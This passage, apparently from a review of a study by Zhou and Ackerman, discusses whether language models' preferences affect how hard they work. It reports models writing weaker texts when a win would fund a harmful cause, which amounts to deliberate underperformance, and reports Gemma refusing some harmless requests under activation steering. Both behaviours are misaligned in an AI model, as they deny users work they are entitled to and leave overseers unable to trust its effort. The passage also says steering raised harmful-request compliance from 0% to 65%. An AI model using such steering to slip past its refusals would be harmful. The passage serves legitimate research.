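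The judges could detect differences in quality. Instructions to make an effort improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations, and calling the model a "world-class" writer or translator instead of a "skilled" one gave its texts a win rate of 61.2%. The models also did not simply ignore what the prompts said about rewards. When a win would fund something plainly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition that named no cause, even after the researchers had removed refusals.

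The choice of rewards may explain part of the null result. In three of the four reward domains, both outcomes saved lives, so a model could consistently prefer one and still have good reason to do its best for either. The political policy domain is a better test because the model may oppose the policies it ranks lowest, but the overall figure combines all four domains. However, Zhou and Ackerman also found that a preferred reward did not improve the work compared with no reward, which counts against this explanation.

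They conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour in other contexts. The claim about motivation follows from their results for these tasks. The claim about other contexts is broader than what they tested, since a preference can guide a decision without affecting how well someone works. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The steering experiments with Gemma also suggest that preferences can affect what a model agrees to do. Pushing the activations in the favourable direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and pushing them in the other direction made the model refuse some harmless ones. If fitted orderings govern behaviour outside the questionnaire,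 the effect is most likely to appear in what a model recommends or refuses to do, rather than in how well it writes.
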